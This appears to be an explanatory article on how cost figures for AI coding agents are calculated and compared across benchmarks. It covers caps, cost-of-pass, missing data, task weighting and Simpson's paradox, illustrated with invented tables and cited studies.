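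The site's main chart also shows costs that include failed attempts beside median times for successful attempts only. For example, it lists Codex at $3.47 and 6 minutes 43 seconds, and a reader could easily assume that both numbers describe the same attempts.

Thirty attempts per configuration is also a small sample, so the difference between 15 passes and 20 could easily be chance. The cost differences are large enough to take more seriously, and *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports similar evidence. It ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. The choice of harness changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points.

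Dai recommends Exo to people who would rather have a harness "quit early than grind". Quitting early helps keep the cost per solution low, but the agent with the lowest cost per solution is not always the best buy. If the figures are again read as cost per pass, Exo's 16 passes cost about $17 and Codex's 20 cost about $69. Codex's four extra passes cost about $53, or $13 each, nearly four times its average of $3.47. Whether they are worth it depends on the value of a solved task. If each one saves $50 of a developer's time, Codex is the better choice despite costing more than three times as much per solution.

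### How a cost cap sets the price of failure

Evaluators often set a cost cap, which is a limit on money, steps or time at which an attempt ends. A successful attempt usually ends when the agent finishes the task, but a failing one may continue until it reaches the cap, so the cap largely determines what a failure costs.

Suppose an evaluator had capped every attempt in the invented table at $5 or $3, and the agents had behaved in the same way up to that point. Spend per solution would have been as follows, with the number of solved tasks in brackets:

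| Cap | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.18 (5) | $6.42 (3) | $6.74 (4) |
| $5 | $2.38 (5) | $4.75 (3) | $2.74 (4) |
| $3 | $2.23 (4) | $3.42 (3) | $1.74 (4) |

A $5 cap doesn't change which tasks the agents solve, but it saves $16 of the $26 that C wasted on tasks 5 and 6. C's mean cost per attempt falls to $1.83, below A's $1.98, though A still spends less per solution. With a $3 cap, A no longer solves task 5, which took $4.00, and C becomes the cheapest by both measures. Only the cap differs between these comparisons, so a headline cost that includes failures is hard to interpret without knowing the cap.

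Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives an extreme example from tests of AI models' hacking abilities. On a challenge that involved moving between machines on a network, the average run cost $40.18, but the average successful run cost only $7.15. Only 4.16 percent of runs succeeded, so the average failure cost about $41.60, nearly six times as much as a success. Irregular explains that successful runs stop at the goal, while some failures use up the full limit of 1,000 steps. On a cryptography challenge with a limit of 100 steps, the average run cost $3.81 and the average success $2.87. Irregular attributes part of the cost difference between the two challenges to their step limits.

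Irregular puts spending per success on the network challenge at $965. If every successful run had finished within $10, a $10 cap would have reduced this to about $240 without losing any successes. But an evaluator can't know in advance that successful runs will stay under the cap, and although they cost $7.15 on average, a few may have cost much more.

No single turn limit suits every kind of task. In the runs that Li and colleagues examined, failures on the Matplotlib repository took 45 turns and successes 20, so a limit of about 30 would have stopped many failures early. But on the Sphinx repository, failures took 36 turns and successes 31. Repeated errors don't reliably predict failure either. Of the 50 successful runs, 36 hit the same error more than once, and more than half of the money spent after a first repeated error went to runs that later succeeded.

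Li and colleagues therefore built a guard that learns from earlier tasks in the same repository. It sets a turn budget somewhat above the length of the longer successful runs. When an attempt exceeds the budget or keeps producing errors, a language model reviews the recent actions and judges whether the agent is stuck. If so, the guard first prompts the agent to try something different, and ends the attempt only if the trouble continues. Used alone with Claude Code on 277 tasks, the guard reduced costs by 7.1 percent with one model and 5.4 percent with another. The pass rate rose by 1.5 points with the first and fell by 1.4 with the second, but both changes could be noise. The savings are far below the 32 percent of spending that went to failures in the earlier runs, partly because much of the cost of a failed attempt comes before anyone can tell that it will fail.

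An attempt that reaches a cap also hides what it would have cost without one, which calls for special statistical methods.

### Cost-of-pass

Spend per solution describes money already spent. A buyer may want to know how much it will cost to get a particular task solved, if the agent can keep trying. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this as the expected cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success:

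v = C / R

If each attempt succeeds with probability R, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average. If attempts cost $9 on average and one in ten succeeds, the cost-of-pass is $90. C is the average cost over all attempts, so the formula C/R still works when failures cost more than successes.

Cost-of-pass is hard to average across many tasks because if an agent has no chance of solving one of them, that task's cost-of-pass is infinite, and so is the agent's average. All three agents failed task 6 in their only attempt at it, so on the recorded outcomes all three averages are infinite and can't be used to compare the agents.

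Erol and colleagues get around this by adding a human expert as a fallback. For each problem, they take the lower of the model's cost-of-pass and the expert's fee. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the average was $2.03 per problem with OpenAI's o3-mini and $15.33 with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

The same method can be applied to the invented table. If a developer charges $50 per task, the average cost per task is $9.48 with A, $25.21 with B and $16.83 with C. C now costs less than B because it leaves fewer tasks for the developer. These averages assume that the buyer knows in advance which tasks to send straight to the developer. If the buyer instead tries the agent once on every task and pays the developer for the failures, the averages rise to $10.98 with A, $28.21 with B and $21.16 with C.

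*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a figure called cost-of-pass, but its numbers match a different calculation, average cost divided by average pass rate. In one setup, Claude Code cost $0.596 per task and solved 74.17 percent of the tasks, and dividing $0.596 by 0.7417 gives the reported $0.804. When every task gets the same number of attempts, this figure equals spend per solution. It is finite as long as the agent solves at least one task.

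The two calculations can give very different answers. Suppose an agent spends $1 on every attempt, always solves an easy task and solves a hard one 10 percent of the time. The cost-of-pass is $1 for the easy task and $10 for the hard one, an average of $5.50. Dividing average cost by average pass rate gives $1 / 0.55 = $1.82. Ten attempts at each task cost $20 and produce 11 successes on average, or $1.82 per success, but ten of those successes are on the easy task. Someone who needs both tasks solved should expect to spend $11, or $5.50 per task.

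Cost per solution is still useful for comparing versions of one agent on the same tasks, because a change that lowers the cost of an attempt may also lower the pass rate. Hu and colleagues wrote instructions to curb wasteful behaviour and tested them with Claude Code on 100 hard tasks. The average cost fell by 1.5 percent, but the pass rate fell by 2.3 points, so the cost per solution rose by 3.6 percent, though changes this small may be noise. In another harness, where the pass rate stayed at 52 percent, the same instructions reduced both the average cost and the cost per solution by about a third.

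Both calculations are unstable when successes are rare. Irregular's network challenge had a success rate of 4.16 percent, which would match one success in 24 runs. If that was the actual count, a 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.1 to 21 percent. At $40.18 per run, a success could then cost anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

A task with no successes isn't necessarily impossible, so Irregular recommends that evaluators report how much they spent before giving up. If many independent attempts all fail, the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate is about three divided by the number of attempts, so the expected cost of a success is at least about a third of the money spent. An evaluator who gave up after spending $10,000 on cheap attempts could report that a success probably costs at least $3,300, which is more informative than reporting an infinite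 cost.

### What retries assume

Dividing by a success rate assumes that retries are independent and that each has the same chance of success. This is most plausible for repeated attempts at a single task, each from a fresh start. It fails if someone applies an agent's average success rate to every task. A's spend per solution is $3.18, but six times that, $19.08, won't necessarily be enough to solve all six tasks. If A's chance on task 6 is one in ten, solving that task alone should cost about $90. If A lacks an ability the task requires, it won't solve the task however much is spent on retries.

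*FC-SWE* (2026), a paper on training software agents, shows how quickly retries become less productive. Its base model made repeated attempts at 500 tasks, stopping work on a task after the first success. It had solved 50 percent of the tasks by the fifth attempt and 60 percent by the tenth. If every task had the same chance of success on every attempt, a model that reached 50 percent by the fifth attempt would have reached 60 percent by the seventh.

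The tasks still unsolved after five attempts were mostly hard ones, so later solutions took more tokens. With up to five attempts, the model used 8.22 million tokens per task, or roughly 16 million per solution. Allowing up to ten attempts raised the total to 13.57 million per task, and each additional solution took roughly 54 million. The average number of tokens per solution so far can therefore be far below the number needed for the next one.

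Retrying also requires knowing that an attempt has failed. In a benchmark, hidden tests detect failures automatically. Even the guard that Li and colleagues built uses the benchmark's grader to determine which earlier attempts succeeded. A software team usually has no hidden tests for a new bug, so a developer has to check the agent's work. An agent that fails more often therefore needs more checks for each solution.

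In the invented table, B needed two attempts per solution and C needed one and a half. Without the cost of checking, B is slightly cheaper than C, at $6.42 per solution against $6.74. If checking an attempt takes $10 of a developer's time, B costs $26.42 per solution and C costs $21.74. C is cheaper than B when a check costs more than 64 cents. A is the cheapest with or without checking, at $15.18 per solution with $10 checks.

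Undetected failures can be even more expensive. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Gemini CLI's attempts left the code with an average of two more failing tests than before, and one attempt by Qwen Code left 543 more. A team that retries without first restoring the original code is no longer attempting the same task.

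## How agents come to be scored on different tasks

Solved-only averages, such as the medians on FrontierHarness, cover a different set of tasks for each agent and usually make costs look too low.

Agents can also be scored on different tasks even when an evaluator intends to count every task. Some tasks won't run, some attempts crash, some cost records go missing, and the benchmark may change between tests of different agents. Some of these problems lower an agent's apparent cost and others raise it.

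### Tasks that would not run

A SWE-bench task needs a working copy of an old codebase and the right versions of the software it depends on, and evaluators can't always get this setup running. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists two typical problems: tests that need network access and dependencies that conflict with the codebase. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, some tests in the original SWE-bench could also fail because of the operating system or the Python version.

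SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that software developers screened for quality. OpenAI left out the same 23 tasks when it tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on it in 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a score of 54.6 percent on the other 477 tasks, or 52.1 percent if the 23 are counted as failures. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* reports 74.9 percent for GPT-5 without an adjusted figure, which would be about 71.5 percent by the same calculation. A model that scored 73 percent on all 500 tasks would therefore rank below GPT-5 on the published scores, but above it if the 23 counted as failures.

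Other evaluators chose different sets of tasks. Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks and later models on all 500, while Epoch AI uses 484.

Counting every omitted task as a failure is deliberately harsh. Of the 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out, 11 had been solved by at least one earlier run on another leaderboard. Removing all 16 from that leaderboard would lower GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9 to 59.8 percent.

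Omitting tasks can distort the mean cost more than it distorts the score. Leaving out 16 of 500 tasks can change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, because each task counts for at most one success, but there is no such limit on what a task can cost. If OpenAI's 23 omitted tasks cost five times as much as the average of the others, the mean for the 477 would be about 16 percent below the mean for all 500. If they were cheaper than the others, it would be slightly above. OpenAI's announcements don't give costs per task, so the direction of the error is unknown, but the 23 are unlikely to be typical, since seven come from Matplotlib, one of the benchmark's 12 repositories.

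### Crashed attempts and missing costs

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands in a terminal. In *Terminal Bench 2.0*, Simon Willison (simonw, 2026) analysed 10,947 attempts by 27 agents at the benchmark's 89 tasks. The share of attempts that ended in an error ranged from 3.1 to 40.7 percent across agents, and 93 percent of the errors were timeouts.

| Outcome | Attempts with recorded times | Average time |
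|---|---|---|
| Passed | 6,415 | 423 seconds |
| Failed | 2,984 | 541 seconds |
| Error | 1,509 | 1,504 seconds |

Of these attempts, 14 percent ended in errors, and they took 34 percent of the running time. An evaluator who discarded them as technical faults would reduce the average time by 24 percent, and by more for the agents that time out most often. The average cost would probably fall too, but not necessarily by as much. Many timeouts occurred on tasks with heavy computation, such as training an image classifier, and an agent waiting for a program to finish may use few tokens.

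Artificial Analysis scores errors and timeouts as zero, so they count towards accuracy. But it leaves attempts with no cost data out of the average cost. This is better than treating their cost as zero, but it skews the average unless those attempts cost about as much as the others.

This assumption looks doubtful in one case in Willison's data. The Mux harness with Claude Opus 4.6 made 445 attempts, but its recorded spending is $37.22 at an average of $0.32 per attempt, so only about 116 attempts have recorded costs. Of those, 101 passed, or 87 percent, compared with 67 percent of all 445. Mux's recorded cost per pass is $0.37, compared with $1.05 for the same model in the Terminus 2 harness, which has costs for all its attempts. Mux may really be cheaper, but costs for about a quarter of its attempts, with passes overrepresented, aren't enough to establish that.

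A wrong cost record can be worse than a missing one. Mux with GPT-5.3-Codex has a recorded total cost of $0.00 for 236 passes, which Willison attributes to a probable reporting fault. The Terminal-Bench team handled a similar problem more cautiously in version 3.0. It kept Grok 4.5's score but removed the model from the cost chart, because the Cursor CLI harness had not reported costs properly.

### Time and memory limits

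Two agents can attempt the same list of tasks under different limits, and a task may be harder with little memory than with plenty. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings, varying only the computing resources.

Under the strictest setting, the system stopped an attempt as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources for the task, and 5.8 percent of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. With no limit, the error rate was 0.5 percent and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest setting. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut the error rate to 2.1 percent but made no clear difference to the success rate, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra memory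 let the agent solve tasks in ways that the tighter limits had prevented. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data science packages, and with tight limits they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which takes much less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Across 227 tasks with ten attempts each, five times as much memory raised the score by 1.5 points.

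Anthropic measured scores rather than costs, but tight limits probably act much like a cost cap. They would reduce the cost per attempt, while the cost per solution could rise or fall.

Time limits can have a similar effect. Anthropic noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when demand is high. A slower model completes fewer steps before the deadline, so an attempt that times out may cost less at busy times.

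Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set its time limits and now allows eight hours for every task. The strongest models rarely or never run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. In their leaderboard runs, Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A shorter limit might have hidden part of that difference.

### Unequal numbers of attempts

Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks, so five attempts at each would make 370. Terminal-Bench's chart of individual attempts shows 370 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 369 for Claude Opus 4.8, but only 272 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 265 for Claude Fable 5. The Terminal-Bench team gives no reason for the difference. The chart includes attempts that ended in errors, so crashes alone probably don't explain it. Since neither 272 nor 265 is a multiple of 74, Sol and Fable 5 must each have more attempts at some tasks than at others.

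Differences in the number of attempts can distort total costs. Terminal-Bench's cost chart runs to $10,000, so it presumably shows the combined cost of many attempts. If the costs are plain totals for the attempts in the other chart, Fable 5's total covers 28 percent fewer attempts than Opus 4.8's, and a reader would have to multiply it by 1.39 to compare the two fairly. The published finding that Sol was about 40 percent cheaper than Fable 5 would barely change, because those two have similar numbers of attempts.

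Uneven numbers of attempts per task can also distort an average. Suppose agent A in the invented table made five attempts at each of tasks 1 to 5 but only one at task 6, and each attempt cost the amount shown in the table. The mean over all 26 attempts would be $1.67 instead of $2.65, because the most expensive task would count for only one attempt in 26. Averaging the attempts at each task first, as Artificial Analysis does, gives $2.65 again, but this method can't correct for a task that has no attempts.

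An evaluator can avoid the problem by running every agent the same number of times on every task. In Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a separate benchmark of scientific tasks, every model made three attempts at each of the 70 tasks.

### Refusals and substitute models

Some coding benchmarks include security work, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which models and their providers often refuse to do. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tested Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, safety refusals occurred in 20.9 percent of attempts. When refusals are that common, the rules for handling them can noticeably change an agent's average cost.

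Artificial Analysis has a different rule for each of three situations:

| What happens | What Artificial Analysis does | Likely effect on average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The provider blocks the attempt | Runs it again, up to ten times, and gives zero if every run ends the same way | Too low if the average omits the cost of the blocked runs |
| The model refuses and the attempt ends | Gives zero and doesn't run it again | Lower, because an early refusal costs little |
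| The agent switches to another model, which finishes the task | Scores the attempt as normal | Depends on the price and token use of the substitute |

Artificial Analysis leaves blocked runs out of its refusal rate once a later run replaces them, but it doesn't say in its method whether it counts the cost of those blocked runs. A customer would normally pay for any tokens used before the block. If the provider blocks several runs halfway through a task, the customer's bill could be much higher than the cost of the one run that finishes.

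When the agent switches models, the cost is hard to attribute. The leaderboard row still lists the original agent's name, although a different and often less capable model did some of the work. The substitute may cost less per token, but it usually can't reuse the first model's cache, so it may have to process the whole transcript at the full input price.

### When the benchmark itself changes

Artificial Analysis launched its Coding Agent Index in May 2026 and had updated it seven times by November. The index combines three benchmarks. Artificial Analysis's version history shows that two of them changed repeatedly:

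| Version | Software engineering benchmark | Terminal benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May | SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| 1.1, June | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| 1.4, August | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| 1.5, September | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| 2.0, October | FrontierCode 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| 2.1, November | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 |

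Some of these changes probably raised the cost per task even for an unchanged agent. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* says that DeepSWE solutions take about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The terminal tasks also became much harder. In Terminal-Bench's own results, Fable 5 passed 83.8 percent of attempts on version 2.1 and 33.8 percent on version 3.0, which is the basis for version 4.0.

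The third benchmark, a set of questions about code repositories, has stayed in the index, although its grading has changed four times. Stricter grading can change which attempts count as successes, and therefore both the solved-only cost and the spend per solution, but it doesn't change what each attempt cost.

Terminal-Bench's version numbers show how much of an evaluation has to be redone after a change. The first number goes up when evaluators have to run the agents again, for example because of new tasks, different prompts or different time limits. The second goes up when they only need to regrade saved work, and the third when old results still stand. Costs from versions with different first numbers may therefore not be comparable. Version 4.0 dropped eight of the 74 tasks, two of them because the latest models solved them every time. Tasks that easy are probably cheap to run, so removing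 those two would tend to raise the average cost.

Artificial Analysis also changed how it combines costs. *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*, its German page for version 1.5, describes a single average over attempts at all 303 tasks, so the 66 terminal tasks made up 22 percent of the figure. In version 2.1, each benchmark counts for a third, so the terminal tasks matter more even if nothing about them has changed. The version history doesn't mention this change, though it lists a new way of pricing cached tokens, based on how often a model's input typically comes from the cache rather than on how often it did during the test.

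Someone who compares an agent's cost in May with its successor's cost in November could mistake a change in the index for a change in the agents. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page advises readers to compare results within the current set of benchmarks.

### Choosing tasks to save money

Evaluators sometimes leave tasks out on purpose because running a full benchmark is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes testing new agents only on tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier attempts solved. A task that every agent solves or every agent fails doesn't help rank them. In a simple statistical model of ability, the information from a task with pass rate p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when half the attempts succeed. The filter removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks and largely preserved the accuracy rankings.

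Ndzomga designed the filter to preserve rankings rather than costs. Srinivasan and Menzies tested how a version of it affects cost estimates. In their simulations, an evaluator spends a tenth of the cost of running every agent on every task, and uses the results to estimate each agent's cost on the whole benchmark. The table gives the median ratio of estimated to true cost, so 0.80 means an estimate 20 percent too low. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research, SciCode covers scientific programming, and USACO consists of programming contest problems.

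| Tasks used for the estimate | SWE-bench | CORE-Bench | SciCode | USACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling difficulty, with pass rates known | 0.796 | 0.834 | 0.822 | 0.986 |
| Middling difficulty, with pass rates estimated | 0.973 | 0.934 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| Random | 0.985 | 0.933 | 0.909 | 0.992 |
| Middling difficulty for accuracy, random for cost | 1.006 | 1.037 | 0.848 | 1.007 |

On SWE-bench, estimating the full cost from tasks of medium difficulty understated it by 20.4 percent. The 27 tasks in this middle band cost an average of $2.59 per attempt, while the 20 tasks with pass rates below 30 percent cost $4.38. All the attempts cost $5,399.89, an average of $3.31 each. The medium-difficulty tasks were 22 percent cheaper than this average, which is enough to explain the underestimate.

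The 20.4 percent figure is close to a worst case, because this version of the filter uses exact pass rates, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. The practical version estimates pass rates from a random set of trial runs, and it uses other tasks if it runs out of those with middling rates. Both features bring in some of the hard tasks, and on SWE-bench the cost estimate was only 2.7 percent too low. Choosing tasks at random gave an estimate 1.5 percent too low, possibly because small samples often miss the rare expensive tasks.

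Srinivasan and Menzies recommend estimating costs from a separate random sample. This worked well on three of the four benchmarks in the table, but on SciCode the estimate was 15 percent too low.

The filter can also change which agent looks cheaper. In the invented table, only tasks 4 and 5 have pass rates between 30 and 70 percent. On those two tasks, the mean cost is $3.00 for A, $4.00 for B and $3.25 for C. C looks cheaper than B, but over all six tasks C's mean cost is $4.49 and B's is $3.21. The filter drops task 6, on which C spent the most, because all three agents failed it.

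### Filling gaps in the cost table

Before comparing agents on SWE-bench, Srinivasan and Menzies had to cut their own data from 50 tasks to the 48 that all 34 runs shared. Recalculating the scores on those 48 tasks changed them by at most 2.33 percentage points, and no agent overtook another. This is good evidence that dropping the two tasks didn't affect the accuracy rankings, but it doesn't show how much those tasks would have added to each agent's cost.

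When a run had no usable cost for a shared task, the run's median cost was used instead. This keeps the task in the table but tends to make the total too low when a few expensive tasks skew the costs.

Suppose one of C's six cost records, chosen at random, is missing. If the median of the other five replaces it, the estimated total averages $22.81, 15 percent below the true $26.95. If their mean replaces it, the estimate averages $26.95. In a real study, the bias depends on how many costs are missing. If only a few of a run's costs are missing, and at random, the choice between mean and median hardly matters.

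However, costs may not go missing at random, because long attempts have more opportunities to crash or lose their logs. If a missing attempt was unusually expensive, its cost can't be recovered from either a median or a mean. For example, if the missing record is C's $20.00 attempt at task 6, the estimate is $0.20 using the median and $1.39 using the mean.

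## How the task mix can reverse a cost ranking

When two averages cover different tasks, the gap between them comes partly from the agents and partly from the tasks. For means, a short calculation separates the two parts exactly.

### Splitting the gap between two means

By solved-only mean, agent A in the invented table costs $1.38 and agent B costs $0.42, so A looks 96 cents more expensive. Both averages include tasks 1 to 3, which both agents solved. On those tasks A's mean is $0.30, or 12 cents below B's. A's average also includes tasks 4 and 5, which B failed, and they raise it by $1.08:

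+0.96 = −0.12 + 1.08

Only the 12 cents compares the agents on the same work, and it favours A.

The same split works for any two means. Write A_s and B_s for the agents' means on the tasks that count in both averages, and A_x and B_x for their means on extra tasks, which count in only one. If extra tasks make up a share u_A of the tasks in A's average and u_B of those in B's, then

A − B = (A_s − B_s) + u_A(A_x − A_s) − u_B(B_x − B_s)

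Two of A's five solved tasks are extra, and their mean cost is $3.00, so the middle term is 0.4 × ($3.00 − $0.30) = $1.08. B has no extra tasks, so the last term is zero.

The task mix can also widen or narrow a real cost gap. A's solved-only mean is $1.14 above C's, but on the four tasks they both solved, A costs 49 cents more. The rest of the gap comes from task 5, which only A solved. B's solved-only mean is 18 cents above C's, but on the three tasks they both solved, B costs 27 cents more. The gap between their means is smaller because task 4, which C solved and B did not, raises C's mean.

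Labour economists use a similar calculation to study pay gaps. *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) traces it to two papers from 1973, one by Oaxaca and one by Blinder. The calculation divides the gap between two groups' mean wages into a part due to different pay for workers with similar characteristics and a "composition effect" due to the groups having different characteristics. Fortin and colleagues warn that this accounting may not explain the mechanism behind a gap. Likewise, the $1.08 measures how much tasks 4 and 5 add to A's average but doesn't explain why B failed them.

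### Simpson's paradox

An agent can be cheaper on every kind of task and still have the higher average. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when someone combines the groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) illustrates it with figures from Edward Simpson's 1951 paper on a medical treatment:

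| | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

In one example, a treatment seemed to help both men and women but made no difference overall, because women recovered less often than men and made up two thirds of the treated patients but less than half of the untreated ones. The reversal was complete in early Covid-19 data, where the share of recorded cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

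The same thing can happen with costs. Suppose agents D and E each attempt 100 tasks, all of which are either easy or hard:

| | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an easy task | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| Cost of a hard task | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| Easy tasks attempted | 40 | 80 |
| Hard tasks attempted | 60 | 20 |
| Total cost | $256 | $140 |
| Mean cost per task | $2.56 | $1.40 |

D is 20 percent cheaper on both easy and hard tasks, but its mean cost is 83 percent higher. Each mean is a weighted average of the easy and hard costs, and hard tasks have three times as much weight in D's mean.

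To split this gap, an evaluator can work out what D would cost with E's mix. D would cost $1.12 per task, 28 cents less than E, so its harder mix accounts for the other $1.44 of its $2.56. The evaluator can also start from D's mix. E would then cost $3.20 per task, which makes D 64 cents cheaper, and the mix accounts for $1.80. Both splits add up to the full gap, so an evaluator who reports one in dollars should say which mix it uses.

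The means can reverse only if the two agents attempt different mixes of tasks. If D and E had attempted easy and hard tasks in the same proportions, D would have had the lower mean. D's hard tasks must also cost more than E's easy ones, or no mix could put D's mean above E's. This condition is easy to meet because coding tasks vary so much in cost.

Success rates usually vary less than costs do. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,156 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject. Excluding a few very small categories, acceptance ranged from 55 percent for performance improvements to 84 percent for routine chores. Doing only chores instead of only performance work would therefore raise an agent's acceptance rate by a factor of only about 1.5. In the TraceLab logs, by contrast, one request in ten cost at least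 eight times the median.

Real agents do get different mixes of work. In the same data, new features made up 52.5 percent of Claude Code's pull requests and 29.2 percent of GitHub Copilot's, while Copilot had nearly twice Claude Code's share of bug fixes. Devin had a lower overall acceptance rate than Codex (61.6 against 77.9 percent) but a higher one on test-writing tasks (64.7 against 59.6 percent), although the difference on test-writing tasks was not statistically significant. Pinna and colleagues measured acceptance, not cost, but comparisons of agents' average bills from everyday use have the same problem, and costs differ more between tasks than acceptance rates do.

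### When the groups mislead

It is tempting to conclude that the figures within groups are always the true ones. Gelman (2009) objects to this assumption, which is common in popular accounts of the paradox, and the invented table supports the objection. Sort the attempts by outcome:

| Mean cost | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | $1.38 | $0.42 |
| Failed attempts | $9.00 | $6.00 |
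| All attempts | $2.65 | $3.21 |

B is cheaper among both successes and failures, yet A is cheaper overall. The overall figure is the right one here because A costs less than B on every task. The group averages are misleading because the groups depend on which tasks each agent solved. B's failures include tasks 4 and 5, which are cheaper than task 6 and so lower B's average for failures. An evaluator should group tasks by something fixed before the attempt, such as the repository or the type of change.

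Even sensible groups may need to be split further. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Some included a line crediting a co-author, usually a human. For four of the five agents, maintainers merged these pull requests at a higher rate than the rest. But across all five agents combined, they merged 53.8 percent of the pull requests with a co-author and 79.8 percent of those without, which on its own would suggest that human involvement hurts. Codex supplied 65 percent of the data, had a high merge rate and rarely credited a co-author, so it raised the combined rate for pull requests without one.

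Separating the agents had reversed the first conclusion, but the new one didn't hold up either when Yu and colleagues divided the data further. Devin's pull requests did 33.5 percentage points better with a co-author, but only 1.6 points better when compared within the same repository. Copilot's advantage fell from 41.2 points to 36.2 within repositories, and to 4.8 after the team also excluded single-commit pull requests, many of which were unfinished drafts. Neither the 1.6-point nor the 4.8-point difference was statistically significant, though the 4.8-point comparison had only 38 pull requests without a co-author.

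Costs could behave in the same way. If one agent's bug fixes come mostly from small repositories and another's from large ones, comparing their costs on bug fixes alone still confuses differences between the agents with differences between their tasks. If both agents have attempted the same tasks, the task mix is identical.

### Medians can reverse too

The paradox can also occur with medians. In the New Statesman, Hern describes a period when the inflation-adjusted US median wage rose by 0.9 percent, although the median fell by 1.2 to 7.9 percent in all four education groups. Brookings' *When average isn't good enough* reports that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 44 fell by about $1,000 between 1982 and 2013, while the median for each racial group rose or stayed flat.

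The median can exaggerate the effect of the task mix. In the example with D and E, D's median is $4.00 and E's is $0.50, an eightfold gap, because most of D's tasks are hard and most of E's are easy. If D went from 49 hard tasks out of 100 to 51, its median would jump from $0.40 to $4.00, while its mean would rise by only 7 cents.

Measuring how much of a gap in medians comes from the task mix is also harder. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, economists' standard method can split only gaps in means. Fortin and colleagues explain that other methods can divide an overall gap in medians into two parts, but that attributing the gap to particular characteristics is more difficult.

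The solved-only medians of A and B show the problem. A's is $0.40 and B's is $0.35, but on the three tasks both solved, A's is $0.30. This gives

+0.05 = −0.05 + 0.10

The sum is correct, but the 10 cents is the difference between A's two medians and can't be calculated from the number of extra tasks and their average cost. The extra tasks cost $2.00 and $4.00, so their mean and median are both $3.00. If they had cost $0.10 and $5.90, their mean and median would still be $3.00, and the effect on A's mean would still be $1.08. But A's median over all five tasks would be $0.30, so the mix would have no effect on it.

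A median can even reverse when the agents attempt exactly the same tasks. Agents F and G are invented for this purpose:

| | Costs of three easy tasks | Costs of three hard tasks | Easy median | Hard median | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent F | $1, $2, $8 | $7, $9, $10 | $2 | $9 | $7.50 |
| Agent G | $3, $3, $3 | $4, $10, $11 | $3 | $10 | $3.50 |

F has the lower median in both groups, but its overall median is more than twice G's. By contrast, an agent with the lower mean in every group also has the lower mean overall, as long as both agents attempted the same tasks and each task has the same weight for both.

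### Equal tasks or equal benchmarks

Even when mean costs are compared on the same tasks, the ranking can depend on how the tasks are weighted. A is cheaper than B on every task, so it has the lower mean under any weights applied to both, but the order of A and C can change with the weights.

Artificial Analysis gives each of the three benchmarks in its Coding Agent Index a third of the weight, so one Terminal-Bench task counts as much as two FrontierCode tasks. Suppose agents A and C had the following mean costs on these benchmarks:

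| Benchmark | Tasks | Share of tasks | Agent A | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | 41% | $3.00 | $2.20 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | 20% | $4.00 | $5.60 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | 39% | $1.00 | $0.70 |
| Average with equal weight per task | | | $2.43 | $2.32 |
| Average with equal weight per benchmark | | | $2.67 | $2.83 |

C is 5 percent cheaper than A if every task counts equally, but 6 percent more expensive if every benchmark counts equally. Running all 322 tasks once would cost $784.00 with A and $746.80 with C. A leaderboard that switched from one weighting to the other could therefore reverse the order of two agents whose costs had stayed the same.

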